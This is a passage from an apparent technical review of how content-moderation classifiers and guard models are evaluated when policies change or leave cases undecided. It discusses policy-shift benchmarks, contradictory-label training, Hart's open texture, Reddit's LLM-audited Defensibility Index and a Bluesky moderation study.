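DynaGuard-4B lost 12 points, while LPG-4B, the team's own model, lost less than two. This is some evidence that LPG-4B handles edited policies better, though its training data included DynaBench items with reshuffled rules. But Qwen3-4B gained six points without getting better at following rules. The edit turned unsafe items into safe ones, which raises the score of any model that rarely flags items. An overall score on an edited set can't replace comparing each item before and after the edit, and Li and colleagues don't report a removal rate for LPG-4B.

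### One item under two policies

A stricter measure counts a model as correct on a post only if it gives the right answer under both policies. For example, "[group] have terrible taste in shoes" is hateful under a policy that covers group insults but not under one that covers only incitement. A model that flags the post under both policies, or under neither, is right half the time but fails this measure.

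*PolicyShiftGuard* uses this idea for images. Its benchmark contains 2,000 combinations of an image and a set of policies, based on 265 images. For each image and type of risk, the Policy Shift Score takes every pair of policies that require different verdicts and calculates the share of pairs with two correct answers. It then averages over these groups. If *b* policies block an image and *p* allow it, and the model is right on *b′* and *p′* of them, the score for the group is:

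(*b′* / *b*) × (*p′* / *p*)

With two blocking and two allowing policies, a model that gets three of the four right has an accuracy of 75% and a score of (2/2) × (1/2) = 50%. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. One that flips a coin scores 25% on average, if only the verdict counts. The table shows averages over familiar and new policies.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
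| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never gets both sides of a pair right, so it must be giving nearly the same verdict whatever the policy. The general-purpose models in the table adapt much better, although even Gemini fails about half the time. Written reasoning also helped here, raising the score of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6 to 29.8.

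PolicyShiftGuard-7B's advantage over Gemini depends partly on the measure. On policies that weren't in its training data, it had the higher Policy Shift Score, 70.4 to 55.9, but Gemini had the higher accuracy, 78.3% to 69.9%. The rankings can differ because accuracy weights every item equally, while the Policy Shift Score weights every group equally. An evaluator should report both, since a platform cares about total errors as well as whether the model adapts.

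OpenAI's 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models, applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to text. The model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the model's answers are right for all of them. These scores fall quickly as the number of policies grows. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time. A model that never flags anything also gets full marks on any post that none of the policies prohibits, so the measure isn't a pure test of policy change.

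### Separate scores for each policy

Other benchmarks vary the policy but score each one separately. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, ranging from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss. Each pair consists of an unsafe image and a version with the unsafe part edited out. The researchers then fine-tuned a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. Scores are F1, except under L1, where they are accuracy because no image is unsafe.

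| Fine-tuned on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Training on L1 produced a model that labeled everything safe, as expected, since that policy never requires another answer. The more informative test, training on L5, raised the score under L5 by 14 points but changed the other scores by less than seven points in either direction. This agrees with the result for political texts, where fine-tuning under one definition mainly improved performance under that definition.

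Separate scores for each policy show that a model struggles under some policies, but they don't show whether it changes its verdict on the images where it should. Llama Guard, for example, got 100% under L1 and an F1 of zero under L2, L3 and L5. The perfect score reflects a tendency to call images safe, so it isn't evidence that the model adapts to the policy. L1 and L5 are also deliberately counterintuitive, so the objection to absurd definitions applies here, though less strongly because the policies are consistent.

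*CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) also shows the limits of overall scores. It reports two F1 scores for LlavaGuard, an image guard model, on the same set of images, apparently 0.63 with LlavaGuard's own policy and 0.66 with one written for the images. The model may have ignored most of the new policy, or it may have corrected some wrong verdicts and made some correct ones wrong. Only comparing the verdicts image by image would show which happened.

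Ghosh and colleagues' own system reads the policy, chooses tools such as a face or text detector, and passes their results to a second model for the verdict. It reached an F1 of 0.93 on LlavaGuard's test set and 0.76 on the other images. LlavaGuard, which is one of the system's tools, scores 0.91 on that test set alone. These scores measure how well the system detects violations, but not how it responds when the policy for an image changes.

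### Training with opposite labels for the same content

A model fine-tuned under a single definition can learn to label items correctly without using that definition. Developers can remove this shortcut by training on the same item under two definitions that require opposite labels. A model that does not use the definition then gives the same label both times and is wrong once.

CoPE, a small moderation model described in December 2025, was trained with this approach on text. Its developers call the method contradictory example training, and it is meant to make the model interpret the policy it receives instead of memorising one.

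PolicyShiftGuard adds a penalty that compares the two cases directly. Let *s*(block) be the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that prohibits an image and *s*(allow) its score for the same image under the policy that permits it. The penalty is:

max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(allow)])

Here *m* is the gap the developers want between the two scores. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. The penalty disappears once the gap reaches 1. Raising both scores together doesn't reduce the penalty, so the model has to respond to the difference between the policies. Other parts of the training objective make sure that each verdict is correct on its own.

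The comparison mattered more than the additional data. The 7B model had an average F1 of 72.9 after a first stage of training with randomly ordered policies. A second stage with matched pairs and the penalty raised it to 76.9, but the same stage without the penalty lowered it to 59.2. At least with this method, including opposite labels in the training data isn't enough.

LPG-4B is instead trained on examples that each come with a newly drawn list of four to ten rules in random order, and the model must give the number of the rule that an unsafe item breaks. This makes it harder for the model to learn that a certain position in the list, or a certain kind of content, always means "unsafe". Evaluators can also check the rule number, because a model that gives the correct verdict but cites the wrong rule may give the wrong verdict when the policy changes.

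Training on matched pairs teaches a model the skill that a two-policy test measures, so the test needs policies that were absent from training. The smaller PolicyShiftGuard-3B, for example, had a Policy Shift Score of 79.0 under the kinds of policy it had trained on and 50.5 under new ones. The second score is the better guide for a platform that writes its own rules.

### Classifiers that never see the definition

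None of these tests works directly on a classifier that takes only the post as input, such as those Khurana and colleagues trained for *DEFVERIFY*. A new definition can affect such a classifier only through relabelling the training data and retraining.

A team can turn this into an experiment by labeling the same training posts once under A and once under B, then training several models on each version with different random seeds. It compares the models on posts that the two definitions treat differently and on posts that they treat the same. Several seeds are needed because even models trained on identical labels disagree on some posts. Suppose the models trained on A and B differ as the definitions require on 60% of the first group and disagree on 8% of the second. If two models trained on A disagree on 7% of the second group, nearly all of the 8% is ordinary variation between training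 runs.

Balagopalan and colleagues similarly trained models on two sets of labels for the same items, but they changed the question put to annotators and kept the rule the same. Relabelling a whole dataset twice is expensive. It is cheaper to relabel only the training posts that the edit affects, if the team can find them.

This kind of experiment tests whether changing the definition used to label the data can change what a model learns. It doesn't show which definition an existing classifier learned from its original labels. To find that out, the evaluator still has to score the classifier on each aspect of the definition, using a diagnostic set.

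## When a definition allows more than one answer

A rule that bans vehicles from a public park clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". In the penumbra, whoever applies the rule has to make a choice that its wording doesn't determine. Legal philosophers call this feature of language open texture.

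Moderation definitions can also allow more than one answer. If a definition covers posts that demean a group, "[group] are disgusting" is a clear case, but "[group] are an acquired taste" could go either way. The definition does cover insults, so this differs from a case where it leaves an aspect unmentioned, but the word "demean" doesn't settle whether this post is an insult.

Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined residents who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't disturb or endanger anyone. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Schauer describes Fuller as claiming that a rule's language alone can never determine an outcome.

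A policy that bans slurs allows two answers for a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. An evaluator who follows the policy's wording will label the post a violation, while one who follows its purpose probably won't, and both may consider the case clear. Evaluators should therefore decide how to interpret a definition before they derive labels from it.

### Scoring posts with two acceptable labels

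Measuring how well a classifier agrees with a definition requires the definition to give each post one correct label. For borderline posts, the definition allows either label. Most datasets hide this ambiguity because they record only the annotators' majority vote. A classifier that gives the other acceptable label is then counted as wrong.

Suppose a definition settles 800 of 1,000 test posts and leaves 200 undecided. A classifier is right on 680 of the 800 and matches the majority vote on 100 of the 200. Its score depends on how the evaluator treats the undecided posts:

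| Treatment of undecided posts | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the majority vote as correct | (680 + 100) / 1,000 | 78% |
| Exclude them | 680 / 800 | 85% |
| Accept either label | (680 + 200) / 1,000 | 88% |

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, found in a synthetic experiment that assuming a single correct answer understates a model's true performance. They propose reporting a range, which in this example would run from 68%, if the classifier were wrong on every undecided post, to 88%.

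Accepting either label when the definition allows both inflates the score as the definition gets vaguer. If the definition left 500 of 1,000 posts undecided, a classifier that was right on 85% of the rest would score 92.5%.

### Reddit's Defensibility Index

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) accept either label when the rules support both. Both researchers work at Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community under its own rules and the platform's. They evaluated more than 193,000 decisions that a model had proposed, none of which Reddit enforced.

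A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as an auditor. It receives the post, the rules, a record of precedents and the proposed decision, which is either to remove the post or to approve it. The auditor's task is to judge whether that decision follows from the rules. It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule, checks whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and assigns one of three levels:

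1. Robustly defensible: an explicit rule clearly authorises the decision.
2. Plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
3. Indefensible: no rule authorises it, or the reasoning depends on something that isn't in the rules.

Two measures summarise the results:

Defensibility Index = decisions at level 1 or 2 / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

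O'Herlihy and Català report both for a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, and for a "balanced" sample of 19,899 that contains extra contested cases. They also compare the model's decisions with those of human moderators.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
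| False negatives that are defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Matches the moderators but is indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

A false negative is a post that moderators removed and the model approved. According to the auditor, the rules allowed about four in five of these approvals. O'Herlihy and Català conclude that agreement scores mostly penalise the model for decisions that the rules permit. The last row shows the reverse problem. The model and the moderators agree on these decisions, so an agreement score counts them as correct, but the auditor can't justify them from the rules.

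### Weighing the Reddit results

The paper's main result is the gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index, which is 46.6 percentage points on the random sample and 33 on the balanced one. But the two measures use different scales, because F1 excludes posts that both the model and the moderators approved, while the Defensibility Index counts every decision. It is fairer to compare the index with the plain agreement rate. On the balanced sample, the model agreed with the moderators on 66.0% of decisions (it disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899), so the gap is still large, at about 21 points.

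The index also favours approval. Most community rules only prohibit things, so a post that breaks no rule can justifiably be approved, whereas a removal needs a rule that authorises it. If 5% of posts clearly break a rule, a model that approves everything makes defensible decisions 95% of the time, which is above the paper's target of 90%. O'Herlihy and Català report neither this baseline nor separate Defensibility Indices for removals and approvals in the two main samples, so it is hard to tell how much of the 92.3% reflects skill at applying the rules.

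The auditor may also be lenient in doubtful cases. It judged 19.4% of the disagreements in the balanced sample indefensible, and the overall index implies that it rejected about 9% of the decisions on which the model and the moderators agreed. Those rates could be accurate if Reddit's rules often permit both outcomes, but an auditor that accepts weak justifications would produce similar rates.

Another flaw in the Ambiguity Index is that it counts some plain errors as ambiguity. If the rules require removal and the model approves the post, the rules support the opposite decision, but the case is not ambiguous. In repeat runs on the random sample, the auditor found support for the opposite decision in 86% to 91% of indefensible cases. Those cases account for about 7 of the index's roughly 22 percentage points in these runs. An index limited to defensible decisions would better measure how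 often the rules allow both answers.

### Adding detail to the same rules

The strongest evidence that the auditor responds to the rules comes from r/AskReddit, a large community that publishes its rules at three levels of detail. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions under each version.

| Rule text given to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
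| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Titles with short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Most of the reduction in ambiguity came from short descriptions. The effect was largest for removals, where the Ambiguity Index fell from 32.0% to 10.2% and the share of removals that a rule clearly authorised rose from 48.5% to 74.6%. This fits the idea that a vague rule makes removals harder to justify than approvals.

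This is a definition-change test of the auditor, so the new rule text must explain the difference in its answers, apart from random variation. The test doesn't show that the new answers are right. A longer text also gives the auditor more to cite, which could make it more confident regardless of what the text says. Adding irrelevant detail of similar length would test for this. AskReddit's moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade, so communities with less developed rules may not have fuller text.

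### Is the auditor measuring its own preferences?

The auditor is itself a language model, so its verdicts might reflect its own preferences instead of the rules. O'Herlihy and Català give four replies to this objection.

They argue that an auditor that simply preferred the classifier's decisions would produce a low Defensibility Index. This seems backwards, because such an auditor would accept more of those decisions and raise the index.

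They next reply with a survey in which 121 people rated how defensible 30 cases were. The rank correlation between these ratings and the auditor's results was 0.66. Each case received well over 100 ratings, but with only 30 cases, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.4 to 0.8. A rank correlation also doesn't test for leniency, because an auditor can put cases in the right order and still accept too many of them.

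The AskReddit experiment is the best of the four replies, since an auditor that ignored the rules shouldn't react so strongly to a change in their wording. The last reply is that ambiguous cases also get less stable scores when the auditor judges them repeatedly. But both results come from the same auditor, so they could both reflect its biases.

In an appendix, O'Herlihy and Català describe a calibration on the balanced sample in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the classifier and the auditor. The fitted values are identical to those in the main calibration. The balanced results may therefore come from a model auditing its own decisions, which O'Herlihy and Català warn can inflate the auditor's confidence. Repeating the audit with a different model would help.

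The paper defines a decision as defensible if it follows logically from the rules and precedents with no added premises. But Hart argued that deduction can't settle penumbral cases. To ban a toy car, you need the extra premise that a toy car is a vehicle, which is the point in dispute. A plausibly defensible decision therefore doesn't meet the paper's own definition. In these cases, the auditor is judging whether an interpretation is reasonable, which is more subjective than checking a derivation and needs more human validation.

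### Models applying Bluesky's policy

A platform can also convey its policy through past decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written instructions with examples, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Team members labelled the posts using Bluesky's published label definitions.

In one condition, models received label descriptions, Bluesky's community guidelines and more detailed rules. In the other, they received the label descriptions and ten typical posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, plus ten safe posts. The table gives F1 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

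| Model | Full written policy | Typical examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were unsafe, so the small differences between instructions and examples mean little. But with examples, Gemma processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly, and the bill for GPT-5.6 was 32 times higher.

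Models did worse when their examples were the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, because they flagged too much. Precedents could in principle show a model how a platform resolves doubtful cases, but these examples showed only which similar posts Bluesky had acted against, not which ones it had allowed. That is one likely reason the models flagged too much.

Detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The team had a language model write many of these rules from the documentation of Hive, a company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. The instructions that Bluesky's human moderators use aren't public, so the study tests how well models follow a reconstruction of the policy.

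Specialised guard models did poorly. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts under its own policy and 0.24 under Bluesky's, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta based it on. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies, scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its general-purpose counterpart.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked models which rules supported their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the same rules when they chose the same label, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation frequencies. The correlation fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels. For posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

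Some of this drop is unavoidable, because each label has its own definition to cite. A model may also cite a rule that didn't affect its decision. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, and their judgments are better evidence that the policy leaves cases open. They agreed little overall (kappa 0.27), and on only 40% of cases where the models were split between "rude" and "safe". But where Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", they preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. Two models can therefore disagree on a post because one has misapplied the policy, even if each can cite a rule.

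### Excluding undecided posts

The simplest response is to leave out of the score any posts for which the definition allows more than one label. HateCheck did something similar by testing only abilities for which the correct label is uncontroversial. The score is then easy to interpret, but it doesn't cover many of the posts that moderators find hardest.

That could be a large omission. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones. Moderators disputed about one in seven cases, often over trolling or other behaviour where a user's intent is hard to read. Language models did worse on these cases than on others.

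However, a dispute doesn't prove that the rules leave a case open. Alipour and colleagues report that in 87% of disputes a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore a post the bot had removed. Many of these removals were probably plain errors by the bot, and a test should include those posts. The 87% is hard to reconcile with their finding that human-only cases account for 54% of the actions in disputes. But even when two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 more days of experience, which suggests some of the original decisions were mistakes.

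An evaluator should exclude a post only after writing down how the definition supports each label, and should do this before running the classifier. Once the results are known, it is tempting to call a post ambiguous because the classifier got it wrong. The evaluator should also report how many posts were excluded and which aspects of the definition they concern.

### Accepting either label

A test can keep undecided posts by accepting either label, but annotators first need a way to record that both labels are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choices with "response sets", in which people select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose annotators and a model would all select both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a borderline comment, but when forced to pick one, the annotators tend to choose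 "not toxic" and the model tends to choose "toxic". The forced choice makes the model look wrong even though its response set matches the annotators'.

When a definition allows more than one answer, the choice of validation method can change which model an evaluator selects. In a toxicity test with five commercial models, the usual method picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that accounts for multiple reasonable answers. A later version of the paper, with nine models and 11 tasks, reports a largest performance loss of 31%.

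If both labels count as correct, though, a classifier can treat similar posts differently without losing points. It might flag "[group] are an acquired taste" for one religious group and allow it for another. Each decision is acceptable alone, but the definition gives no reason for the difference. An evaluator can test for this by filling the same undecided template with several groups that the definition treats alike and reporting how often the classifier gives them all the same label. Giving both labels full marks also ignores Hart's view that one decision in the penumbra could be better than another even if logic didn't require it.

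### Rewriting the definition

Only changing the definition can settle what the classifier should do. Majumdar and colleagues had to do this for their own annotators. Two annotators labelled 100 posts in a pilot, discussed their disagreements, and wrote explicit rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. When they went on to label the 1,000 random posts, they initially disagreed on 31. They resolved 21 of these through discussion, which also led to further refinements, and a third annotator decided the other ten.

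Any extra rules that annotators follow belong in the stated definition, or at least in public annotation guidelines. The prompts that Majumdar and colleagues describe don't include their annotators' extra rules, so some of the models' apparent errors may be consistent with a reasonable interpretation of the policy in the prompt.

Adding detail to a definition has drawbacks. O'Herlihy and Català argue that vague principles let moderators handle new situations, and that very specific rules create loopholes. New wording also has its own borderline cases. For example, if a rule exempts "political criticism" of a religious organisation, someone must still decide when criticism of the organisation becomes an attack on its members.

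The right response depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing whether an existing classifier follows its dataset's definition can't rewrite that definition, because the test would then measure agreement with a different one. It is better to exclude posts the definition leaves undecided and check consistency separately. A platform that keeps finding the same undecided cases should rewrite the rule.

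Platforms can also leave doubtful cases to people. O'Herlihy and Català propose automating decisions only in communities with a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%, which would cover 78.6% of the decisions they examined. They report that this reduces the rate of indefensible decisions by 64.9%, but the rates they give fall from 5.66% to 2.72%, a reduction of about 52%. Because the proposal sorts by community rather than by post, moderators in a community with vague rules would still have to review obvious violations, while the model would decide doubtful posts in communities that pass.
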